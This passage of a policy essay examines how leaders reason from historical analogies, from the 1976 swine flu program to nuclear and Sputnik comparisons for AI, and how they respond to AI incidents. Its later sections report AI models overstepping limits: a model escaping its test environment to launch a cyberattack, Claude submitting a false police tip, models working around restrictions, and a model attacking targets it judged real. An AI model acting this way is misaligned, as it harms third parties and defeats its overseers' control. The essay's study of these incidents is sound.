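| Young soldiers caught it in a crowded camp | A rival flu virus was outcompeting it there |
| Young adults lacked protection | Antibiotics could treat the pneumonia that had killed many people in 1918 |
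| A quiet period followed the first outbreak | There was time to make a vaccine |

In the spring of 1918, an outbreak at an Army camp came months before the disease spread widely, so the quiet at Fort Dix was not very reassuring. Most of the differences were about how deadly the disease would be. The list therefore cast more doubt on Mathews's figure of a million deaths than on the fear of a pandemic.

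Neustadt and Fineberg point out that for 1918 to repeat itself, the virus had to both spread and be severe. If each had a chance between 2 and 20 percent, the range of the advisers' private odds, the chance of both was between 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 25. Multiplying those odds by Mathews's figure of a million deaths gives an average of 400 to 40,000 deaths. Over most of that range, $135 million for a vaccine looks like a reasonable purchase. Exaggerating the likeness to 1918 made it harder to see that ordering the vaccine and injecting it were separate decisions, though it did not make the order wrong.

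At the March 10 meeting, Russell Alexander, who taught public health at the University of Washington, asked at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and store the vaccine instead. He thought people should be slow to put foreign material into 200 million bodies. According to a *New York Times* reporter who was there, nobody answered him. Neustadt and Fineberg think Ford could have ordered the vaccine in March and delayed the injections until there was a second outbreak of a stated size. Because he committed to both at once, he had no agreed reason to reconsider when the virus did not reappear.

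Sencer's staff had a serious argument against waiting. A shot takes two weeks to give protection, while the virus makes people ill within days and can cross the country by plane. The program's later record partly supports them. It vaccinated 6.4 million people in the second week of November, and at that rate 200 million would have taken 31 weeks. People would surely have come forward faster during a real epidemic, and leading sceptics later said they could have planned and carried out the vaccinations within two months. But two months is a long time in a severe epidemic, so waiting would also have been risky.

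A timeline would have revealed a different problem, which was liability for vaccine injuries. In January 1976, before anyone knew of the Fort Dix virus, the CDC proposed a law to compensate people injured by vaccines. Someone in the Surgeon General's office sent the proposal back with the note "This is not a problem." That summer the manufacturers could not get insurance and would not release the vaccine without protection against lawsuits. The program stalled until August, when Congress made the government responsible for claims.

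Placement would have helped Ford judge his advisers. On March 24 he asked a room of scientists for a show of hands, and every hand went up. But Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu specialist, had just published a piece in the *New York Times* on his theory that pandemics came every eleven years. Another adviser hoped to show the value of epidemiology, which he thought got too little credit, and Cooper wanted to make Americans keener on preventive medicine. These motives were honorable, but they made the scientists' agreement weaker evidence than it looked. Alexander was not in the room because nobody had suggested inviting him.

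### What followed

Vaccinations began on October 1. Ten days later three elderly people in Pittsburgh died shortly after their shots, and nine states suspended the program, although investigators found no link to the vaccine. By mid-December more than 40 million people had received it (45 million, according to Sencer and Millar), twice as many as in any previous flu season. The pandemic never came. Officials found one case of swine flu, in Missouri, that they could not trace directly to pigs.

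In November a Minnesota doctor reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. More reports followed, and the government suspended the program on December 16. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) reports that 1,098 people nationwide developed the syndrome between October and January, 532 of whom had recently been vaccinated. Some of the 532 would have developed it anyway. The paper puts the added risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or somewhat under 400 per 40 million. Neustadt and Fineberg give the risk of death as about one in two million, which implies some 20 deaths per 40 million vaccinations.

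Sencer and Millar argue that it is better to overreact when lives are at stake, though they accept that the decision to start vaccinating because of the Fort Dix outbreak deserves "serious question and debate." Their principle is a good defense of what Ford did in March, but a weaker one of starting vaccinations in October without reconsidering. By then, more than six months had passed without a second outbreak, so each shot was less likely to help anyone, while its risks were unchanged.

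### The brigade that had always been there

In the summer of 1979 the American government got into trouble over Soviet troops in Cuba because it did not know how they had come to be there. The New York Review of Books recounts this case from Neustadt and May. In July Senator Richard Stone told President Jimmy Carter of rumors that Soviet combat troops were in Cuba, and satellite photographs confirmed the rumors. Carter was trying to get the Senate to approve SALT II, a treaty with the Soviet Union limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Cyrus Vance, now secretary of state, privately warned a few members of Congress before the news got out. One of them, Senator Frank Church, faced a hard reelection race against an opponent who called him soft on the Soviets. Church publicly demanded that the "brigade" leave at once. Some of Carter's staff guessed that Moscow was testing the president.

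Nobody asked when the troops had arrived. They had almost certainly been there since 1962, when Kennedy asked the Soviets to take them home, was refused and dropped the matter. The intelligence agencies had forgotten about the troops, and nobody called Rusk or McNamara, who were both still alive. By the time officials worked out the truth, the treaty had been delayed for months and had lost many supporters. Carter withdrew it from consideration after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. When one of Vance's aides explained the mistake to Dobrynin, the ambassador asked how he could expect anyone in the Kremlin to believe it.

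The review's suggestion that the affair may have tipped the Soviet decision to invade goes beyond the evidence. A timeline probably would not have kept Church quiet, since he needed an issue, but it would have let Carter answer him with a date the same day, which might have ended the matter.

### Do the methods work?

Neustadt and Fineberg were cautious about how much difference better thinking could have made in 1976. They wrote that Sencer and the others, with 1918 in mind, would presumably have gone ahead anyway, though perhaps on a smaller scale.

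The published case for the methods rests on examples like these, which Neustadt and May chose knowing how each one ended. Once insurance had become a problem, it was easy to see that it belonged on the list in March. Their leading success is the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which, as Donato notes, ExComm examined its analogies unusually carefully. But that was 24 years before their book came out, and Kennedy's secret concession on the Jupiter missiles also helped to end the crisis.

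Vietnam is a harder test of the book's advice because two officials followed much of it. In 1964 Ball listed sound differences between Vietnam and Korea but persuaded almost nobody. Bundy's 1965 memorandum on the French war easily met May's minimum of three differences, and it supported the policy that Johnson's government already favored. Neustadt and May regarded it as advocacy and thought Bundy should have used the France of 1950 or 1951 for his comparison. Someone who wants a particular answer can list both similarities and differences and still reach it.

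Nobody seems to have run a controlled test of the methods, though one would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give officials an unfamiliar crisis, randomly assign half of them to fill in the lists, and compare how well each group predicted what happened next.

Experiments on analogies offer some indirect evidence. Ghilani and colleagues found that people who knew more about a present situation mostly ignored lessons from the past, which suggests that listing the known facts could weaken a bad analogy. But listing similarities and differences only helps people compare two events, which they already do fairly well. It doesn't help them think of a better analogy, which was harder for people in the studies that Spellman and Holyoak reviewed.

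Comparing several cases might help leaders use history better. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *History and Foreign Policy* (2016) recommends looking at two to four past episodes and treating an analogy as the start of an inquiry. George and Bennett describe political scientists' more formal version, in which a researcher looks at the same few aspects of every case. Its purpose was to discourage leaders from relying on a single analogy.

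Harvard's Applied History Project, which Graham Allison and Niall Ferguson founded, carries on Neustadt and May's work. Its best-known product is Allison's study of 16 cases in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. Comparing 16 cases is better than relying on one vivid memory of 1914, but the study's value depends on which cases Allison counted and how closely they resemble the United States and China. Its wide readership shows that officials want this kind of help, but not that it improves their decisions.

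### Historians who reject lessons

Some historians think the effort is misguided. Stieb (2024), in *History Has No Lessons for You*, argues that every event depends on chance and on circumstances that will not recur. Specific lessons therefore do not apply to new cases, and lessons general enough to apply are too obvious to need history. Lessons also contradict each other, as those of Munich and Vietnam did in the debate over Kuwait. Stieb, who teaches at the U.S. Naval War College, wants officials to study history to learn how the present came about and why other societies see it differently.

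Stieb's main example is the American troop increase in Iraq in 2007, which some officers took as proof that the same approach would work in Afghanistan. He answers that Iraq's insurgency was urban while Afghanistan's was rural, that the Taliban had a safe haven across the border, and that many Sunnis in Iraq had turned against al-Qaeda on their own. Neustadt and May asked for this kind of list of differences, and Donato uses the same two wars to argue for their methods. Stieb's advice to learn how the present came about also closely resembles Neustadt and May's third step. He disagrees with them mainly about whether leaders can draw a course of action from a past case, though he allows that history may indicate which policies are more likely to succeed.

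He is probably right that general lessons are obvious, but people can still fail to apply them. In 1979 nobody asked how long the Soviet troops had been in Cuba, although it was an obvious question.

Donato replies to Stieb that leaders will reason from the past whatever historians tell them, because they have nothing else to go on when a problem is new and time is short. The evidence from Korea, Vietnam and swine flu supports him on this point. Telling leaders to avoid analogies is therefore unlikely to work, but the evidence doesn't show that teaching them to make lists will work any better.

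Much depends on whether the person in charge wants the answers. On January 30, 1978, while Neustadt and Fineberg were still writing their study for Califano, his advisers met to discuss another strain of flu. This time they had a set of specific questions in front of them, but nobody made them go through the questions one by one. Neustadt and Fineberg concluded that only the secretary could have insisted on it.

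## Which past events are leaders using to understand AI?

Donato argued that leaders will reason from the past whenever a problem is new and time is short, and artificial intelligence (AI) fits that description. In LawAI's 2023 review *AI is Like…*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 comparisons for AI. Many are images, such as a parrot, a brain or a black box. Fewer are past events, but officials use these for several of the tasks on Khong's list, above all to judge the stakes, identify an opponent and find a remedy.

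### A second Manhattan Project

Chris Wright, the American energy secretary, has repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. In February 2025 he told reporters in Albuquerque that a second Manhattan Project was coming, and he praised the first for ending the Second World War early and saving American lives (Grover, 2025). Three days later he was at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where wartime plants had enriched uranium for the bomb. "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project," he said in a statement (Department of Energy, *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab*, 2025). That November President Trump created the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI. His order called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (White House, 2025).

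The comparison implies that victory over a rival power, now China, is at stake and that the government should lead a crash program. American policy has not gone that far. The government owned the Manhattan Project and ran it in secret, whereas OpenAI, one of the companies that build the leading AI models, co-hosted the Oak Ridge event. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that in September 2026 the vice president still preferred working with such companies to regulating them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for American policy, estimates that the original project cost 0.4 percent of GDP, which would be about $120 billion today, and notes that corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects."

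Officials seem to have borrowed the Manhattan Project's urgency and prestige more than its organization. *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that they also likened the Genesis Mission to the Apollo moon program. Apollo was public and peaceful, so anyone using the two programs as a plan would have had to choose between them, though a speech could invoke either.

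Wright also had reason to think of the bomb because his department grew out of the Manhattan Project and still runs laboratories that the project founded. At Oak Ridge, he compared AI to the Manhattan Project while promoting nuclear energy to power it (WPLN's *We’re at the start of Manhattan Project 2*). He may well believe the comparison, but it supported an expansion of energy production that he wanted anyway.

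The original Manhattan Project also offers less comfortable lessons. Its scientists feared a German bomb, but Germany never came close to building one, and the Americans carried on after Germany surrendered. Soviet spies obtained the design, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Winning the race gave the United States a nuclear monopoly for four years, and a much longer arms race followed.

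### DeepSeek and Sputnik

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that it said rivaled American ones and had cost far less to develop. According to Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill*, the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment," after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. In the Congressional Record's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said on January 27 that the announcement "has been called" a Sputnik moment and that it was "precisely why" he had made AI a priority in the previous Congress.

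Schumer gave a fuller version the next day (Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*). He called the news a "wakeup call," warned that China was catching up and asked for legislation and investment. In this comparison, national leadership is at stake, and the remedy is to spend more and recover the lead, as the United States did after 1957. This is one of the clearer cases of an analogy used to sell a decision, because Schumer already favored the policy and had borrowed the words. Senator Mike Rounds, responding to the same chatbot, said the country was "on the right track."

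DeepSeek's model was striking for its low cost. Leaders could have concluded that American companies were spending too much, but the Sputnik analogy favored investment. The analogy is also a poor guide to how far behind a country is. After 1957, many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in Moscow's favor, when the United States was actually ahead in missiles.

### Two lessons from the internet

Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired a May 2025 hearing on AI, also talked of a race whose winner "will dominate the coming decades," but his economic comparison was to the early 1990s (Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*). At the hearing he promised a bill modeled on the light regulation that Congress and President Clinton chose for the early internet. He credits that restraint with making American companies dominant and sees heavy regulation as the danger.

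Other legislators remember social media, which grew up under the same light regulation, as a failure to avoid repeating. "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media," Senator Richard Blumenthal said at a hearing on AI in May 2023. In this analogy, the stakes are harm to users, especially children; the opponents are the companies; and the remedy is to regulate AI before it is everywhere. Cruz and Blumenthal can both be right about the past, since light regulation may have both enriched companies and harmed their users. Each senator's lesson also fits his party's usual view of regulation, so it is hard to tell whether the history of the internet influenced either senator's position.

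How officials classify AI can matter more than what they say in speeches. American law protects online services from liability for much of what their users post. Maas explains in his review for LawAI that a court might extend some of this protection to a chatbot if it treats the chatbot like a search engine, but would hold the company responsible for the chatbot's answers if it treats them as the company's own content.

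### Products, panels and laboratories in Europe

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act draws on product safety law. Although this comparison does not come from a vivid event, it plainly guided a decision, because the Act copies details of product safety law. Companies must assess high-risk systems before selling them, as makers of machinery or medical devices do. Maas warns that treating AI as a product neglects risks that arise during development. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use, and legislators later had to add separate rules for models like the one behind ChatGPT, which have no single use.

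In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, proposed an international panel of AI experts and cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as his inspiration. The AI panel published its first full report in January 2025. Its organizers did not have governments approve summaries line by line, as the climate panel does, which would have been slow for a subject that changes every few months. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a plan for large shared computing centers and likened it to CERN, the European physics laboratory. Her comparison implies that European researchers lack equipment and should pool their money to get it. Both models are specific enough to have influenced the plans, but a politician who already wanted a panel or a laboratory would also look for a respected example.

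### Arms control as Washington and Beijing remember it

The closest thing to an arms control agreement on AI concerns nuclear weapons themselves. In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans, not AI, would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says this took a year of grinding diplomacy. Two years later Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

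Bessent said in May 2026 that the US and China would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from hostile non-state groups (Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The plan resembles nuclear non-proliferation, in which rivals cooperate to keep a weapon from others, but this does not show that anyone was reasoning from the Cold War. Two governments with a common interest could arrive at the idea without any precedent.

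Americans usually remember arms control as the story of two rivals who came close to war in 1962 and then learned to limit the danger. Mark Beall, an American advocate of an AI agreement, describes raising this history in Beijing in QOSHE's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026). His Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." An official in a communist state has good reason to remember the Soviet collapse most, even though arms control did not cause it. One remark by an unnamed person cannot establish what the Chinese leadership thinks, but it fits the experience of Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, who says in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that the Chinese see any American proposal for limits as "a trap." When the two sides met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated the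 danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to American export controls.

Some Americans have the same suspicion about China. A July paper from the think tank NIPP (2026) argues that China wants an AI agreement because it intends to cheat, as Germany did under the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union did under nuclear arms control. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes avoiding the comparison and holding a modest exchange of technical practices, with nothing to negotiate. Each side would have fewer commitments to break than under a negotiated agreement, but would also gain less.

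### How far is AI like a nuclear weapon?

The method of listing likenesses and differences suits this comparison, because so many proposals depend on it. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The likenesses they cite are substantial. Both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, affect the balance between rival powers and could do harm on a global scale. Both also depend on a scarce input that governments can try to control, fissile material in one case and advanced chips in the other. The main differences are these:

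| | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Governments from the start | Mostly private companies |
| Visibility | Large plants, radioactive material and detectable tests | Software is hard to inspect, though data centers are large |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own fissile material | Anyone who obtains a trained model can copy the file |
| Demonstration | Hiroshima, while one country had the bomb | Wide use before any agreed proof of catastrophic danger |
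| Control | A bomb has no aims of its own | A model can act against its owners' wishes |

Trained AI models can be copied, which weakens the case for controlling chips as if they were uranium. A spy who stole a bomb design in 1945 still had to deliver it to a country that could produce plutonium. A thief who steals a trained model has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it, and no theft is needed when a developer publishes its model for anyone to download, as DeepSeek did. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. But they are easier to track than software, so several of the scholars Hatz reviews would build inspections around them.

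AI lacks the consensus about danger that followed Hiroshima, as scholars often note, but even that consensus did not produce agreement on what to do. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear work, and the Soviet Union rejected it as a way to preserve American dominance. Sullivan met much the same objection over AI eighty years later, without a comparable demonstration of its dangers. Such a demonstration might therefore do less for cooperation than people waiting for one expect.

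Control is the most important difference between AI and these past events for the idea of a race. Whoever built the atomic bomb first could decide what to do with it. The danger in Cuba in 1962 came from officers who might fire without orders, not from the warheads themselves. In 2026, one of OpenAI's models broke out of its test environment and mounted a cyberattack on another company, as Senator Maria Cantwell told a hearing of the Senate Commerce Committee. A country that wins a race to build a more capable system of this kind may not control it, and no one would expect that from studying the Manhattan Project or Sputnik.

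*Superintelligence Strategy* adapts the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction," in which each state holds back from seeking dominance through AI because its rivals could sabotage the attempt. Nuclear deterrence requires only that a country can strike back after an attack, while this version requires it to detect a rival's project and disable it before it succeeds, which is much harder when the project is mostly software.

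### What research on AI analogies has found

Hatz concludes that the nuclear comparison is useful even where AI and nuclear technology are not much alike. It gives people terms for describing rivalry, shows which policies failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to take seriously. Researchers also learn something when they find that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. This is a good defense of the scholarship, because scholars have time to list the differences, but an energy secretary at a press conference conveys only the similarity. Hatz also notes that early studies concentrated on the 1940s and later ones on treaties and inspections, and suggests that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can study it.

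Maas does not want officials to give up analogies either, but he worries about unreflective ones, which hide the alternatives and can become fixed in law. For example, comparing AI with nuclear weapons draws attention to geopolitics and proliferation and away from AI's effects on jobs. He is cautious about how strong such effects are. In a 2011 experiment he cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" favored law enforcement more than people who read about it as a "virus," but law enforcement was the more popular answer in both groups.

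Much of the later work sorts metaphors into types. Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025) describes several such schemes, including one with eight ways of attributing human qualities to AI. *Regulating AI* (2026) examined official documents and found that many American state committees explained AI through inconsistent metaphors instead of a precise definition. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) attributes policy debates that repeat old quarrels over biotechnology, nuclear energy and the internet to an "analogy trap". It proposes another analogy, in which AI is a new actor in society alongside existing ones. None of this work shows whether an official who used a different comparison would have decided differently. Khong could use private papers to test whether officials were sincere in the analogies they drew about Vietnam, but few such papers on AI are open yet.

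### The alarm that was false last time

In September 2026, Trump compared warnings about AI to failed predictions, writing that the people who said AI would kill everyone were "the same people" who had said global warming would do so within twelve years (Raw Story, *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas*, 2026; Hernandez, *Trump Vows to Propel AI Advancement*, 2026). The comparison implies that the stakes are low and that his opponents are alarmists who should be ignored. But a forecaster's past errors are at most a reason to trust that forecaster less. Many of those warning about AI are people who build it, and climate forecasts have no bearing on whether they understand their own systems.

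Two months later, after meeting Xi, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "may be too super" (jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*). He may have changed his mind, or the comparison may never have had much to do with what he thought. He may also have seen no conflict between the comparison and the guardrails, since Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he rejected worldwide rules on the same trip.

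## Will political leaders learn too much or too little from early AI incidents?

Officials who compare AI with the Manhattan Project or Sputnik reason from events that did not involve AI. In 2026 they could also learn from AI incidents, which are events where an AI system causes harm or acts in a way that shows it could.

The theories suggest that leaders will learn too much from an incident that hurts people in their own country and seems to have a simple cause, because it is easy to remember and its lesson seems obvious. They also suggest that leaders will learn too little from incidents that a company brings under control, that only specialists understand or that stay secret. The near-miss experiments suggest that a government that takes a risk and suffers no harm may come to see it as safe. These predictions are about what leaders believe, but most of the evidence so far is about what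 they said in public and what their governments did.

### Which disasters change policy

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how disasters affect American policy in *After Disaster* (1997). He calls a disaster a focusing event if it is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and concentrates that harm on a particular place or group. Officials and the public must also learn of it at almost the same time, because otherwise whoever knows first has time to influence how others understand it.

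Even a true focusing event mainly draws attention, and laws tend to follow when an organized group already has a proposal. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for over a decade before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act within seventeen months. Hurricanes do far more damage, but Birkland found few groups pressing Congress to prevent the next disaster, and debate after a storm centered on relief.

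Leaders may respond to a crisis with a proposal that was already available but doesn't address what went wrong. In 1962 Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects abroad. A government reviewer had already kept it off the American market under existing law. Congress responded by reviving a stalled drug bill. The bill's main new requirement was proof that drugs work, though nobody doubted that thalidomide worked as a sedative.

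### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. The containment building held nearly all the radioactive material, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the average dose to people nearby was smaller than that from a chest X-ray. But two days into the accident, the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and about 140,000 people fled.

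The commission stopped issuing operating licenses for almost a year. President Carter appointed an independent panel under John Kemeny, a mathematician, which reported that October. It blamed poor training, confusing control rooms and a complacent regulator more than the valve. Better training and redesigned control rooms followed, addressing two of the problems the panel had identified.

The reaction to the 1979 Three Mile Island accident was strong given how little measured harm it caused, but the accident was also evidence about how likely meltdowns were. A 1975 government study had put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By 1979 American commercial reactors had run for a total of about 500 years. If the study was right, the chance of at least one meltdown by then was about 2.5 percent. If the real risk was ten times higher, the chance was about 22 percent.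 The accident was therefore about nine times as likely if the higher risk was correct, so it was reasonable to become much more worried.

American utilities had been canceling reactor orders since the mid-1970s as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed, so the common view that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island ended reactor construction in the United States is too simple. President Carter continued to support nuclear power after the accident. He had trained in the Navy's nuclear program and helped take apart a damaged Canadian reactor in 1952, so first-hand experience may have steadied him, though the 1979 oil crisis gave him another reason.

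Officials had learned far less from an earlier near miss. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and the operators found the problem in about twenty minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues in writing, but no clear warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

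By Birkland's conditions, the AI events of 2026 should have had less effect than Three Mile Island:

| | Harm | Who suffered or was at risk | Who knew first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Little, but a sign of much worse | The plant's neighbors | Officials and the public, within hours |
| False police tip | Almost none | One police department | The company |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation | None, only a warning | Nobody in particular | Everyone at once |
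| Cryptographic weaknesses | None reported, but a sign of much worse | Almost everyone | The companies, then the government |

### A false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model indicated on the site's form that it might have information about a case. The site's records show that the tip was marked as spam, and it never reached detectives.

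The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. The police said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and that companies must stop their systems from sending false information. According to The Business Times, they also called the delay "unacceptable." Anthropic published a report on October 9, and said it had briefed the White House and told every agency involved in similar cases.

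A city police department has no authority over how a company tests its models, so it can do little more than protest. The White House had settled on voluntary commitments from AI companies a week before the police heard about the tip, and its officials still relied on those commitments in December. This looks like the weak response the theories predict for a contained, technical event.

A weak response to the tip was partly right. Ordinary spam filtering dealt with it, so the tip was little evidence that AI will overwhelm the police with false leads, though it was better evidence of how models behave. Anthropic described most of the incidents in its report as "persistence," in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task.

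Leaders could easily have learned too little from an early AI incident by accepting the first explanation of it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported on July 30 that several models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. An official who read this might have decided that companies only needed to disconnect their tests from the internet.

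In a later analysis, Anthropic edited the record of one test to give Claude Mythos 5 more reason to think its targets were real. The model recognized that real harm was now more likely but attacked anyway. Disconnecting the tests would have prevented the break-ins without changing that behavior. Anthropic thought such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and found that the models never hid what they did. The Philadelphia task involved no cyberattack, so it suggests that a much milder form of overstepping can occur without one.

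### A resignation that reached the Senate

In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a post that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." The post passed 150 million views, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). He left two months before his shares would have vested, which made the warning more believable. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent.

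Prominent researchers had given similar warnings since 2023. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) attributes the greater effect of the Anthropic employee's warning to Hubinger's support within hours. A senior colleague's agreement is a sensible reason to take the warning more seriously than one from a single unhappy employee. But Congress learned from the resignation what people at AI companies believe, not about any new accident or experiment.

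Senators reacted quickly. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that members of both parties might introduce a bill the following week. Such a bill usually takes more than a day or two to write, so the resignation probably sped up work already under way. Leaders of several AI companies called for more oversight that Saturday, and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, discussed legislation with Senator Amy Klobuchar the same night. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) described a "duty of care," under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable precautions. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

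Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy." By September 29, bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

That day Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill without a formal vote. It would have created an AI Safety Board, given the board access to new models 45 days before release, and required companies to report safety incidents within 30 days. Senator Ted Cruz objected. His reasons included the power the bill gave the board, conflicting state laws and the race with China, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

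Also on September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page promise of "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. When a reporter asked why the companies should regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people."

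The accord came about three weeks after the resignation, which is quick for Washington. But Coxon had complained that competition makes companies reckless, and the accord left each company responsible for its own safety. Outside evaluation may catch some dangerous models, but a company that slows down still risks losing ground to one that doesn't. The power to block a release would have addressed the complaint better.

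By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called its culture "broken," according to Digital Market Reports. His departure does not seem to have prompted a similar push in the Senate. By then Congress was turning to the November elections.

Leaders may have learned something. Cruz had spent much of the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI, and in September he was negotiating a federal bill on catastrophic risk. His beliefs may have changed, or he may have wanted to override the states another way. Either way, a law also needed agreement between the parties and probably the president's signature.

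### Secret findings and quick action

Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5 that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said in their joint statement that they had both promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot work out how long the government took to respond.

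The American government's public response began on December 2, when the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive American systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. The same day, the NSA and two other government offices said in a separate statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat." Cryptocurrency prices plunged. By Saturday an American official was assuring people that "Bank accounts are not being drained" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

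The two messages could both be true, although they sounded contradictory. Suppose a file must stay secret for ten years and its owner needs three years to change systems. If attackers will be able to read it in eight years, the owner is already five years late, even though nobody can read the file today.

Officials acted on a secret, highly technical finding before anyone reported harm, although such a finding would be expected to teach leaders too little. Their response also fitted the cause, because the newer standards do not share the weaknesses. The remedy was ready, since the government had published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, and Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that national security systems already faced a January 1 deadline. The NSA employs people who understand codebreaking, and no major company stood to lose from being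 told to use better codes. Technical difficulty seems to matter less when specialists inside the government are already responsible for the problem.

Leaders could learn the wrong lesson from this success. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the companies' conduct to their promises in the White House accord and called cooperation essential. But the companies might have done the same without an accord, because security researchers had long reported flaws before publishing them and the companies themselves depend on encryption. A company would lose much more by reporting a dangerous fault in its own best-selling model.

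Leaders may also conclude that it is safe for companies to build models that can break codes, because this time the discoverers reported what they found. Anthropic and OpenAI warned that other laboratories could make similar discoveries. The secrecy makes that risk hard to judge, much as hiding the missile trade made it hard to judge what had resolved the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

### Did the state laws come from incidents?

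California and New York passed AI laws based mainly on forecasts. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. In their June 2025 report, the experts drew on the histories of tobacco, energy and the early internet, and argued for more openness before harm occurs. Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, that September. It targets the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. No AI model was then known to have caused harm on that scale. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, also before the incidents of 2026.

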